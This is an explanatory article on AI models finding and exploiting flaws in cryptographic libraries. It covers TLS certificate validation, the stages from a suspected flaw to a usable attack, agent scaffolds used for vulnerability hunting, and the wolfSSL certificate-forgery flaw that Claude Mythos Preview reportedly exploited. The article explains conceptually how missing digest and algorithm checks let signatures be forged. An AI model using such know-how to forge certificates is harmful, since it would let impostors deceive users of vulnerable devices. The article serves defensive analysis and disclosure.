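# Can AI models build working exploits for cryptographic and certificate-validation software?

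## Certificates, digital signatures and the meaning of a working exploit

Cryptographic libraries such as OpenSSL and wolfSSL are shared code that other programs call to encrypt data, sign it and verify signatures. Browsers, phone apps and connected devices rely on such a library to check that the machine at the other end of a connection really belongs to the bank, shop or manufacturer it claims to. The library does this by validating the machine's certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named website, device or organisation. Certificate validation is the set of checks that software makes before it accepts a certificate as genuine. If the checks have a gap, an attacker may be able to impersonate someone else without breaking the underlying mathematics.

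Security researchers have searched for such gaps by hand for decades, and AI models now find them too. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that its Claude Mythos Preview had built an exploit for wolfSSL that let an attacker forge certificates. The significance of that result depends on what counts as an exploit, because people use the word for anything from a crashed program to a completed theft.

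### One visit to a bank's website

When a customer types their bank's address into a browser, the browser and the bank's server set up a connection under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects most web traffic. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* sets three aims for TLS: the browser can authenticate the server, nobody else can read what the two exchange, and nobody can alter it without detection. These should hold even against an attacker who completely controls the network.

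The connection opens with a handshake, which follows a fixed order. The browser sends a random value, a list of the encryption methods it supports and its half of a key exchange. The server picks a method and sends its own half, and both machines compute the same secret keys from the two halves. Everything after that is encrypted. The server then sends its certificate and a signature over the handshake, made with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. A final pair of messages confirms that both sides hold the same keys and ties the server's identity to those keys.

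The encryption starts before the browser has established who is at the other end, so a connection to an impostor would be encrypted just as well. The impostor can copy the bank's certificate, which is public, but can't produce the handshake signature without the bank's private key. A different certificate that ties the bank's name to the impostor's own key would help.

Certificate authorities (CAs) exist to prevent this. A CA is an organisation that signs certificates, and browsers, operating systems and devices trust its signature. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate and Certificate Revocation List (CRL) Profile* (Cooper, Santesson and colleagues, 2008) specifies what a certificate contains and how software should check it. A certificate includes the subject's name (here the bank's), the issuing CA's name, the subject's public key and a period of validity, all covered by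 the CA's signature. A browser has only a limited number of CA public keys built in, so it often needs a chain of certificates, in which one of those CAs has signed an intermediate CA's certificate and the intermediate CA has signed the bank's.

Validation starts at the trusted end of the chain and works towards the bank's certificate. The software checks each certificate's signature with a public key it already trusts. It then checks that the current date falls within the period of validity, that the CA has not revoked (withdrawn) the certificate, and that the issuer's name matches the CA whose key it used. If these checks pass, it uses the public key in this certificate to check the next one. It must also check that every certificate except the last belongs to a CA, because otherwise the owner of any small website could sign a certificate for any bank.

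Finally, the program has to compare the name in the last certificate with the address the customer typed. Rescorla's standard leaves this check to the protocols and programs that run on top of TLS, which have to specify how they verify identity. A program can therefore verify every signature correctly and still accept a valid certificate for the wrong site.

A failure at any of these points should end the connection. Cooper and colleagues allow a library to use any algorithm, as long as its outward behaviour matches that of the standard's procedure. As a result, there are many independent implementations of the same rules, and each can contain its own mistakes.

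### What a signature does and does not protect

According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a digital signature is meant to assure the reader that the claimed signer signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. The signer makes signatures with a private key, which is kept secret. Anyone may have the corresponding public key, which is used to verify them. The approved methods aim to make it infeasible for someone without the private key to produce a valid signature on a new message.

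In most of these methods, the software runs the document through a hash function to get a digest, a short fixed-length fingerprint of the data, and then signs the digest with the private key. (EdDSA, one of the approved families, in its basic form takes the whole message instead.) With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two documents with the same digest, so a signature on the digest serves as a signature on the document.

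A digital signature authenticates a document only if the verifier checks it against a digest computed from that document. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) requires the verifier to compute this new digest with the same hash function the signer used. Without this step, the arithmetic establishes only that the holder of a certain private key signed a certain digest, which may not be the document's.

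A certificate authority (CA) signs a digest, or short fingerprint, of a certificate's contents. Software that verifies the signature has to compute that digest from the certificate it is checking. If it instead relied on a digest supplied by the sender, an attacker could take a genuine signature and its matching digest from one certificate and attach them to another that the CA never signed, and the forged certificate would pass the signature check.

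Verifying a signature does not establish whose key made it. NIST gives the example of a person who generates a valid key pair, signs a message and claims to be the President of the United States. Certificates tie keys to names, but they are themselves signed, so the chain of signatures has to end at a CA key that reached the user by some other trustworthy route, normally with the browser or operating system.

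NIST warns in its standard that conformance does not ensure that a particular implementation is secure. The forgeries discussed here exploit flaws in implementations. If the code around the signature method omits a comparison, an attacker can forge a signature without breaking the method.

### From a suspicion to a usable attack

Suppose a bank's phone app uses a library with a bug in a rarely used part of its code. The library checks a signature, finds that it does not match, and continues as if it did, so it accepts some certificates that it should reject. An attacker would still have to do a lot of work, in five steps, to use this bug to empty an account.

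The first stage is a suspected flaw. Someone reading the source code notices that nothing seems to act on the result of the comparison. The suspicion may be wrong, because a later function may catch the error or no real certificate may ever reach that code.

A flaw is confirmed once somebody has ruled such things out and established that the library departs from the standard. How hard this is depends largely on the type of flaw. A memory-corruption flaw lets input read or overwrite memory it should not reach, and standard tools stop the program when this happens. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that Anthropic used such a tool on the output of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and that all 112 flaws it sent to the makers of the Firefox browser were real. The imaginary library instead has a logic flaw. Its code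 runs without crashing but does not enforce what the specification requires, so the program never does anything a tool could recognise as forbidden. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no near-perfect way to check the model's reports of flaws of this type.

A proof of concept comes next, and it demonstrates that someone can trigger the flaw. For the imaginary library, this could be a test certificate with a nonsense name that the library marks as valid when a small test program passes it in. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that a proof of concept establishes only that the bug is reproducible or reachable, and leaves open whether an attacker could do harm with it. The test program might call an internal function that the banking app never uses, or the trick might work only with names that no bank has.

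A working exploit is an input or program that reliably uses a flaw to achieve the attacker's goal on the real software in a stated configuration. In this case, that would be a certificate with the bank's name and the attacker's own key that the unmodified library accepts every time in the app's configuration. Many confirmed flaws never lead to a working exploit. In tests by Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old memory flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, which they judged would be difficult to turn into a working exploit. It found another in software that isolates cloud customers from one another, but failed to build an exploit for it. It also found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences.

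Another flaw in the same tests proved more serious than it might have looked. The model found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a server operating system, and built an exploit that gave anyone on the internet full control of a machine running a certain file-sharing service. Carlini and colleagues write that from the source code alone, they might have expected a standard defence to block the exploit, and that only the attempt revealed that the defence did not apply there. Exploits are therefore useful to defenders too, because they show how serious a flaw is.

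The last step is a usable attack, which combines a working exploit with everything else needed to harm a real target. However clever the forged bank certificate is, the attack succeeds only if the attacker can get a customer's phone to connect to the wrong server, the phone runs the flawed version of the library, and the app has no second safeguard, such as a list of the keys it expects.

### Zero-days, N-days and severity scores

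The significance of an exploit depends partly on who already knows of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the maintainer, so no patch exists. An N-day is a flaw already disclosed but not yet patched everywhere. Carlini and colleagues argue that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days. The patch shows where the mistake was, and the time an attacker needs to write an exploit is then the main protection for unpatched machines. The distinction also matters when testing models, because a model that exploits an N-day may be recalling something from its training data, whereas a zero-day is by definition unpublished.

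Once a flaw becomes public, it usually receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies it in a shared catalogue by year and serial number. The FreeBSD flaw is CVE-2026-4747. The number lets vendors, newspapers and system administrators refer to the same flaw, but it doesn't show whether an exploit exists.

Most entries also carry a score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) describes as a way to capture a vulnerability's principal characteristics in a number that reflects its severity. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023. In the bands that NVD lists for version 3.0, scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 are medium, 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and 9.0 to 10 are critical.

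News reports tend to quote the base score, which covers only the intrinsic qualities of the flaw. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), published by FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, stresses that the base score measures severity, not risk. According to the security company Rapid7 (2023), a score that also includes threats and the user's own environment comes much closer to risk, but only the organisation that runs the software can supply that information. The imaginary library would probably get a high base score once somebody confirmed its flaw, and the same score a year later, whether or not anybody had written an exploit by then. A critical rating is therefore no evidence that a flaw has moved beyond the second of the five steps.

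### Models, agents and human help

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. On its own, a language model only takes in and produces text. It can identify a possible flaw but can't confirm it, because it can't run anything. An agent is a model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and uses that result to choose the next action. An agent needs a scaffold (some researchers call it a harness), which is the program that runs the model with tools.

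Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. It starts an isolated computing environment without internet access, containing the software under test and its source code, and gives the model a short instruction to look for a vulnerability. The agent reads code, makes a guess, runs the software to test it, and repeats this as often as it chooses. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with a proof of concept and steps to reproduce it. To avoid hundreds of duplicate reports, each agent focuses on a different file. The model rates the files beforehand from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to contain anything interesting. A final agent discards reports that are true but trivial.

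Reports that an AI built an exploit can obscure how much of the work people did. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD exploit fully autonomous, meaning that no human took part in finding or exploiting the flaw after the first request. They mention that an outside research company had got the older Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with human guidance. In their own work on web browsers, the model found and combined the first pieces by itself, and researchers then worked with it to make the result more severe. A headline could describe all three cases the same way. Even in the first case, people had written the scaffold and chosen the target. The account also comes from the model's developer, and when it was published over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders could examine very few of them.

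How far frontier models get through the five steps without human help depends on the kind of flaw. The trade publication Help Net Security, in *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, notes that the gap between finding a bug and building a working exploit has always slowed attackers, and judges that it has narrowed substantially since Mythos Preview. For memory-corruption flaws the gap is wide to begin with, because a tool confirms the flaw in seconds but it is hard to get past the defences that operating systems and browsers have built up against this kind of attack.

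Exploiting a logic flaw in certificate validation is difficult for different reasons than exploiting a memory-corruption bug. No tool flags the error, so the model, or a person guiding it, has to know what the standard requires and show that the library does something different. Memory protections don't stop the attack, because it corrupts no memory. If the library accepts a certificate with a bank's name and the attacker's key, the attacker has already achieved most of the exploit's purpose. Some models will probably do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other, so a high score on browser exploits is rather weak evidence that a model can get a forged certificate accepted.

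## Flaws in cryptographic software and how models find them

Cryptographic code can fail in several ways. The type of failure determines how much an attacker gains and whether ordinary testing tools can find it.

### What an attacker gains from each type of flaw

Memory corruption is a danger wherever a library parses certificates or messages, which means splitting a string of bytes into fields. The library has to do this before it can tell whether the bytes are genuine, so the parsing code handles whatever a stranger sends. In CVE-2025-15467, a flaw of this type fixed in January 2026, OpenSSL could write past the end of a buffer while reading an encrypted message in a format that secure email uses. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities*, this can let attackers run their own code remotely. They could then do far more than forge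 a certificate. But they would first have to find a program that accepts such messages from strangers, which an ordinary visit to a website does not involve, and then get past the machine's memory defences, or the program would only crash.

Some memory flaws leak data. Heartbleed, which became public in April 2014, let anyone on the internet read parts of the memory of many OpenSSL servers, sometimes including their private keys. An impostor with a bank's private key can use the bank's real certificate instead of forging one.

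Forgeries mostly come from missing or mismatched checks in signature verification. The best-known example is Apple's "goto fail" flaw, disclosed in February 2014. A duplicated line of code made iPhones and Macs skip part of the check on the server's handshake signature and treat it as passed. On the affected connections, an impostor with a copy of a bank's certificate could pass for the bank.

In January 2020 Microsoft fixed CVE-2020-0601, a Windows flaw that the US National Security Agency had reported. Windows did not properly validate certificates with elliptic-curve keys, a common type of public key, so an attacker could make a certificate that appeared to come from a trusted CA. Microsoft warned in particular that malicious programs could appear to be signed by a legitimate company.

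CVE-2022-21449, a cruder flaw in Java, came from omitting a check that the signature standard requires. As a result, Java accepted one kind of malformed signature for any message under any key. Java's developers introduced the error when they rewrote the code from C++ in Java, a language that prevents most memory corruption but did not prevent this mistake. Oracle, which maintains Java, gave the flaw a severity score of 7.5, while Neil Madden, who found it, wrote that his employer had rated it 10. The wolfSSL flaw that Mythos Preview exploited, CVE-2026-5194, also belongs to this class. As with the imaginary bank app, the attacker's main remaining task is to get a victim to connect to the wrong machine.

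Other flaws undermine the encryption of a connection. Encryption hides a message but doesn't by itself stop anyone from altering it, so modern methods such as AES-GCM attach an authentication tag, a short value that the sender computes from the key and the message. The receiver recomputes the tag and must discard the message if the two differ. If the code skips this comparison, an attacker on the network can change messages undetected. With AES-GCM, flipping one bit of the encrypted text flips the same bit of the decrypted text. An attacker between the two machines could therefore alter the amount in a payment order without being able to read the rest, if they knew the order's layout and made a good guess at its contents.

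Many methods also need a one-time value, or nonce, which the software must never use twice with the same key. If a sender encrypts two messages $p_1$ and $p_2$ under AES-GCM with the same key and nonce, the random-looking stream that hides them is identical. An eavesdropper who combines the two encrypted texts bit by bit cancels it out:

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = p_1 \oplus p_2$$

If a stream cipher encrypts two messages with the same key and nonce, an attacker who obtains both ciphertexts can combine them to get the difference between the messages, and can often work out both messages from that. The damage is worse with the common elliptic-curve signatures, where an attacker who obtains two signatures that share a nonce can calculate the private key with simple algebra. In 2010 hackers used this method to recover the key with which Sony signed PlayStation 3 software. If a certificate authority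 made the same mistake, an attacker could sign certificates for any website.

Timing leaks usually take much more patience to exploit. They occur when the time a computation takes depends on a secret, so an attacker who measures it often enough can work out the secret. David Brumley and Dan Boneh used this method in 2003 to recover the private key of an OpenSSL server on their local network. In August 2025, AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, reported three flaws in OpenSSL. One of them, CVE-2025-9231, was a timing leak on certain processors in the code for a Chinese signature standard. AISLE measured the leak but did not try to recover a key over a network, which would be the hardest part.

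In all of these cases, the code incorrectly implements sound mathematics. Models have also begun to find weaknesses in the mathematics itself. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two that Anthropic researchers found using Mythos Preview, neither of which affects any system in use. One halves the effective key strength of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody has deployed, and the other speeds up the best attack on a shortened version of the AES cipher by a factor of 200 to 800, according to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*.

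### Why random testing misses logic flaws

Fuzzing is the standard automatic way to find bugs. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random or slightly altered inputs and keeps those that make it crash. Fuzzing works without any understanding of the program and has found a huge number of memory-corruption flaws.

Testing misses some flaws. The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Finds 500+ High-Severity Flaws Across Major Open-Source Libraries* (2026) describes one that Claude Opus 4.6 found in CGIF, a GIF library. Triggering it takes a very specific sequence of operations, which is easier to work out by understanding the compression method than to hit by chance. Anthropic said that tests could run every line of the library, and take every branch in both directions, without exposing the flaw.

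A more basic problem with logic flaws in certificate validation is that the fuzzer can trigger one without detecting it. If it happens to produce a forged certificate that the library accepts, the library returns "valid", as it does for a genuine certificate, and the program exits normally, so nothing prompts the fuzzer to keep the input. The fuzzer will rarely produce such a certificate anyway, because almost any change to the signed part of a certificate invalidates the CA's signature, and the library then rejects the certificate before running most of the other checks.

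Without a crash, there is also no automatic test of whether a reported flaw is real, so somebody has to compare each report with the standard by hand. Carlini and colleagues list ease of verification among their reasons for concentrating on memory flaws, and The Hacker News reports that Anthropic had likewise used Opus 4.6 to prioritise severe memory corruption. Published AI-found flaws therefore lean towards the type that is easiest to confirm, and large totals are weaker evidence of how well models find certificate-validation flaws than they appear.

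### Comparing libraries with one another

In 2014, Chad Brubaker, Suman Jana and colleagues found a way to detect certificate-validation flaws without relying on a crash. They collected real certificates from the internet and randomly recombined their parts into about eight million artificial ones, which they called "frankencerts". Then they gave the same certificates to several TLS libraries. The libraries are supposed to enforce the same rules, so if one accepts a certificate and another rejects it, one of them is probably wrong.

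The tests produced 208 discrepancies, many of them caused by serious flaws. Two of the libraries, MatrixSSL and GnuTLS, let the owner of an ordinary website with a certain old type of certificate act as a CA and issue certificates for any other site. The tests also covered CyaSSL, now called wolfSSL.

Comparing libraries cannot reveal a misreading of the standard that they all share. When their results differ, a person still has to work out which library is wrong, or whether the standard allows both answers. Brubaker and colleagues also had to sign the frankencerts with keys that they had configured the libraries to trust, since otherwise every library would have rejected every certificate. The method therefore mainly tested the rules about names, dates and who may act as a CA. It probably would not have caught a mistake like Java's, which only shows up when the signature itself is bad.

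### How a model searches

A language model can identify a possible flaw without a crash by comparing what the code does with what it is meant to do. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a login function. Mythos Preview recognises that the function should admit only authorised users, so it can identify a way around the login as a flaw.

To search the imaginary bank app's library for flaws, the agent might first read the code that verifies signatures, its documentation and the relevant part of the standard. It would then write down what the code should guarantee, for instance that a certificate passes only if the signature matches a digest computed from that certificate. Next, it would look for a path through the code where this guarantee might fail, and write a small test to check. If the library accepted something it should reject, the agent would write a report and a second run of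 the model would review it.

Anthropic ran a bug-finding agent on over 100 popular Python packages, most of them unrelated to cryptography. One was NumPy, a package for numerical computing, where the agent examined a function that draws random numbers from the Wald distribution. It read the function's description and existing tests before testing the function itself. Numbers from this distribution should always be positive, but the agent found that the function sometimes returned negative ones. A fuzzer that only detects crashes would have missed this error. The agent's proposed fix was wrong. The researchers traced the error to a numerically unstable calculation and repaired it themselves.

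Here, a violation of the stated guarantee signals a flaw, as a crash would elsewhere. Once the guarantee is written as a test, a computer can detect any violation. But the model wrote the guarantee and may have misread the standard. A second run of the same model could easily misread it the same way, which is one reason review by another run can't replace a proper checker. In Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview, professional security contractors validated the most severe findings before anyone reported them to a maintainer.

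Models also use shortcuts that experienced human researchers use. According to The Hacker News, Opus 4.6 found a flaw in Ghostscript, a document-processing program, by reading the history of changes to its code. Past fixes are good clues because the same mistake may remain elsewhere in the program. The Hacker News also reports that the model found a flaw in OpenSC, a smart-card library, by searching for calls to functions that programmers often misuse.

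Some flaws lie in how pieces of code interact. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic had Claude go through more than 17,000 configuration options in 25 open-source projects. In one project, one option required clients to prove their identity with certificates, and another was supposed to delay that check. Using both turned the check off, and the software gave no warning. Testing either option alone would not have revealed the problem, which had gone unnoticed for 21 years.

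Most runs find little, so a search consists of many cheap attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran their scaffold about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for under $20,000 in total. The run that found the most serious flaw, a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it. They used the same approach to find weaknesses in the code for TLS, AES-GCM and SSH (a protocol for logging in to remote machines) in some of the most popular cryptographic libraries. They write that these weaknesses let an attacker, for example, forge certificates or decrypt communications. When they published in April 2026, two of the three flaws they singled out were still unpatched, and they gave no technical details of any of the three.

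### AISLE's twelve OpenSSL flaws

OpenSSL fixed twelve flaws on 27 January 2026, and AISLE says its autonomous analyser found them all. The company began analysing OpenSSL in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*. The flaws were in more than eight parts of the library, and some dated back to 1998. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISLE's claim that it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received a CVE number for 2025. OpenSSL patched seven more flaws in April 2026, and Fort's *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* credits the company's system with five of them. Fort adds that half of the findings shipped with fixes that AISLE had written.

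OpenSSL's maintainers decide what counts as a vulnerability in OpenSSL, so their acceptance of the flaws is better evidence than a tally from AISLE, which has a product to sell. Their records also qualify AISLE's claim a little. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits CVE-2025-11187, a moderate-severity flaw in the handling of a file format for storing keys, to two AISLE researchers and a third person from another company, Metadust. So someone outside AISLE could also find at least one of the twelve. "Autonomous" also describes the search but not everything that followed. Stanislav Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, says in AI Magazine's *AISLE Researchers Identify 12 New Security Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL Using AI-Driven Discovery* that AI discovered the flaws and his research team validated them.

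CVE-2025-15467 was the most serious of the twelve. Most of the others were low severity, and TechRadar describes them as crashes, memory handling errors and encryption weaknesses. At least one, CVE-2025-15469, was a clear logic flaw. OpenSSL's command-line signing tool ignored the end of very large files, so a signature that seemed to cover the whole file covered only the first part. None of the twelve let an attacker forge a certificate. They show that an AI system can find confirmed flaws in one of the world's most closely examined cryptographic libraries, but they don't show how well it would do at the type of flaw Mythos Preview exploited in wolfSSL.

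### Proofs in place of crashes

Formal verification offers another substitute for the crash. Someone writes a mathematical specification of what a program must do, then proves that the program does it for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker verifies each step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models very well. If the model writes a faulty step, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again, so its mistakes waste time but do no harm.

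Experts need years to verify software by hand, according to Metz in *Cyber Defence*. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that took a few weeks and attempted to verify 123 open-source libraries. The work started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which try a large sample of inputs and can miss the bad ones, whereas a proof covers every input. Anthropic expressed the expected outcome of each test as a property of the compiled program, Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them.

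EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test feeds data into a library. The proofs show that for each entry point, the program exits normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. They apply to a mathematical model of a machine with a RISC-V processor, Linux and a fixed amount of memory, on which the program does one thing at a time. Most phones and servers have other processors, so the result doesn't automatically carry over to the versions of these libraries that people run.

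Trying to prove that a program can't crash also exposes the cases in which it can. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several bugs that Claude found in the process. One, in an image decoder, appears only with about 64 MB of input and over 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would rarely try. Another was a logic error that made it possible to bypass a limit on loading files.

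A proof that a program never crashes does not show that it rejects forged certificates. A library that accepted every forgery could satisfy the property, because it would exit normally each time. The proof would rule out forgeries only if the original fuzz test contained an assertion about them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, make the general point that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes deciding what to prove. Their employer sells verification services, but the argument holds regardless.

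Cryptographic algorithms often already have the right specification, because the published standard defines exactly what the code should compute. Apple has published proofs that its code for two new quantum-resistant algorithms conforms to the NIST standards. Microsoft Research's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* (2026) describes similar work on Microsoft's cryptographic library, with AI agents helping to scale it up. Such proofs can rule out logic flaws as well as crashes. Certificate validation is harder to verify this way, because its rules fill a long document in English and some depend on the program that uses the library.

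The libraries of Cryspen, a company that specialises in verified cryptography, show that verified software can still have bugs its proofs do not cover. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), published in March by Symbolic Software, a rival firm of cryptography specialists, describes five bugs in Cryspen's code, in addition to the eleven that the firm had already reported. The most relevant was in Bertie, Cryspen's own implementation of TLS 1.3, which had been a subject of formal verification research. Bertie's client checked that the server could sign the handshake with the key in its certificate. It did not check who had issued the certificate, whether it had expired or which website it named, so an impostor could use a certificate they had made themselves. Omitting the name check might be excusable, because Rescorla's TLS standard leaves it to the application that uses TLS, but the name can't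 be trusted unless the issuer's signature has been verified. Even if all the proofs about the handshake were correct, the client could not establish the server's identity.

A second bug was in a component that lets rustls, another TLS library, use Cryspen's code. The component rejected about 75% of valid signatures of a very common type. Each of these signatures contains two numbers, and each number has an even chance of needing an extra byte that the code couldn't handle, so both fit only a quarter of the time. An attacker gains nothing from this bug, but it suggests that nobody had tested the component much, since the chance of ten valid signatures all passing is about one in a million.

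The same component left the authentication tag off messages sent under the older TLS 1.2. Symbolic Software treats this as the loss of all integrity protection, but it also says the receiving machine would reject the messages and the connection would fail, so the flaw disrupts connections more than it helps an attacker. In another library, a digest for one mode of a new signature scheme was 32 bytes long where the standard requires 256. Cryspen's tests missed the error because the expected answers came from the code being tested.

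Cryspen and Symbolic Software disagree about whether the verified code itself contained bugs. In February, Cryspen said nobody had found any so far. *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (Symbolic Software, 2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", quotes and contests that statement. Symbolic Software says it found wrong specifications, and false proofs that got through because Cryspen's build system did not check proofs by default. Code can match a wrong specification exactly and still be insecure, so much of the disagreement is about whether the specification counts as part of the verified code. Replying for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) said that it is important to be precise about what such proofs guarantee, and that the company had begun to revise its documentation accordingly. Relations between the two firms were bad by then, and Cryspen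 had blocked Symbolic Software from its code repositories, so the harsher judgements should be read with some caution. The missing checks in Bertie are easier to confirm because its source code is public.

Symbolic Software mentions no use of AI in its account of the TLS bugs, so the bugs are evidence of the limits of verification, not of what models can find. A model did test verified code in a smaller case, described in kirancodes.me's *Who watches the watchers*. A programmer had a Claude agent spend a weekend testing lean-zip, a file-compression program with machine-checked proofs. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and decompressing the result returns the original. That theorem doesn't cover a malformed file from an attacker. Over 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the application's own code, but it did find two bugs, one of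 them in the runtime software that the program depends on. Both were outside what the proofs covered, according to the passage quoted in jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026).

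## The wolfSSL flaw, from discovery to a claimed certificate forgery

wolfSSL is a cryptographic library for connected devices and other small systems, made by a company of the same name. In March 2026 Anthropic reported a flaw in it that a fuzzer would have trouble detecting, because the library simply accepted signatures it should have rejected. wolfSSL has confirmed the flaw, so there is little doubt that it was real. The evidence that Mythos Preview also turned it into a working certificate forgery comes almost entirely from Anthropic.

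### From the report to the announcement of an exploit

Anthropic logged the flaw, sent it to wolfSSL and received an acknowledgement on 26 March 2026, according to its public entry, *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*. The entry labels the first step "discovered or logged", so the model may have found the flaw somewhat earlier. Late that evening, Anthropic also recorded a hash commitment, a fingerprint of a secret document that can later be used to prove the document existed on that date.

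wolfSSL gives its time to fix the flaw as one day. The fix reached users in version 5.9.1, which the company released on 8 April, and the flaw's CVE record became public on 9 April. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *wolfSSL security advisory (AV26-344)* (2026) followed on 13 April and urged users to update.

At this point the public knew of a critical flaw but had not heard of an exploit. Solar Designer's *wolfSSL 5.9.1 CVE and non-CVE fixes* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which wolfSSL thanks Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic for the report and does not mention an AI model.

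Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced an exploit on 22 May, 44 days after the patch became available. It is an update on the programme in which about 50 partner organisations use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic says it follows the industry convention of waiting about 45 days after a patch before disclosing a flaw, to give users time to install the patch. It made its entry for the flaw public on 2 June.

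### What the library failed to check

wolfSSL's advisory describes two missing checks, one on the size of the digest and one on the type of algorithm.

A signature is tied to a certificate only through the certificate's digest. A 256-bit digest has $2^{256}$ possible values, but a 16-bit digest would have only 65,536, so many certificates would share each one. A genuine signature on one certificate would then also be valid for the others with the same digest. NIST's signature standard therefore sets a minimum digest size, which wolfSSL did not enforce.

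wolfSSL also did not check that the signing algorithm named in a certificate matched the CA's public key. Every certificate includes a standard code, called an object identifier (OID), for the algorithm its CA used to sign it. The CA's public key is also made for a particular algorithm, and the two must match because each algorithm has its own rules for what counts as a valid signature. With both checks missing, a signature could pass without being tied to the contents of the certificate.

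The official CVE record, MITRE's *wolfSSL ECDSA Certificate Verification* (2026), describes this mildly, saying that the flaw could lead to "reduced security" if the attacker also knows the CA's public key. That condition hardly restricts attackers, because CAs publish these keys.

The flaw affects wolfSSL versions from 3.12.0 up to, but not including, 5.9.1. Manufacturers choose which algorithms to include when they build the library, and a build is affected only if it can verify ECDSA, the common elliptic-curve signature method, and also has at least one of two newer methods enabled, EdDSA or the quantum-resistant ML-DSA. In these versions, adding either newer method to a build that had only ECDSA exposed it to the flaw.

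wolfSSL's advisory lists several affected algorithms, including the older DSA, while the CVE record mentions only the verification of ECDSA certificates. Both identify the same combination of algorithms as the dangerous one.

### Three severity scores

wolfSSL scores the flaw at 9.3 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-5194 Detail* (2026) displays that score but has no assessment of its own under the same version. NVD did score the flaw under the older version 3.1, at 9.1, according to the fuller record published by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability catalogue. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5194* (2026) gives 10.0, which Red Hat, a Linux company, marks as a draft.

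| Scored by | CVSS version | Score | Access the attacker needs beforehand | Harm spreads to other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL, in MITRE's record | 4.0 | 9.3 | Low | Yes |
| NVD, in GCVE's record | 3.1 | 9.1 | None | No |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | 10.0 (draft) | None | Yes |

NVD and Red Hat rated the flaw the same on every metric but one. Red Hat judged that the harm spreads beyond the flawed component, and this difference alone explains why its score is 10.0 and NVD's is 9.1. wolfSSL scored the flaw 9.3 but used a different version of the scale, so the gap between its score and the other two means little. All three scores are in the critical range.

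All three scores also rate the attack as simple and requiring no user action. This fits a device that connects to its manufacturer's server automatically, once an attacker has got between the two. However, none of the scores is lowered to account for the work of getting into that position.

### What "billions of devices" counts

According to Anthropic, billions of devices worldwide use wolfSSL. wolfSSL's own security page also mentions billions, but that count covers all the computers, servers and devices that TLS and its predecessor SSL protect, whichever library they run.

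Anthropic's figure, if correct, counts all devices that contain the library. Neither company says how many of them were vulnerable, but the number must be smaller. A vulnerable device has to run an affected version, built with the affected combination of algorithms, and use wolfSSL to check certificates. A web server that never asks its visitors for certificates, for instance, may not check any.

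A count of this kind can include software that isn't affected. For example, the source code of the database program MariaDB comes bundled with wolfSSL, so a simple inventory would list MariaDB as affected. Red Hat says none of its MariaDB packages are, because it builds them with OpenSSL instead.

The figure suggests that the flaw could have reached a lot of equipment, and manufacturers of embedded devices are often slow to pass on updates. But the figure doesn't show how many devices an attacker could have deceived.

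### The evidence for the exploit

Anthropic says that Mythos Preview "constructed an exploit" that would let an attacker forge certificates, for example to make a fake website for a bank or an email provider look perfectly legitimate. The forgery could only fool visitors whose software checks certificates with wolfSSL.

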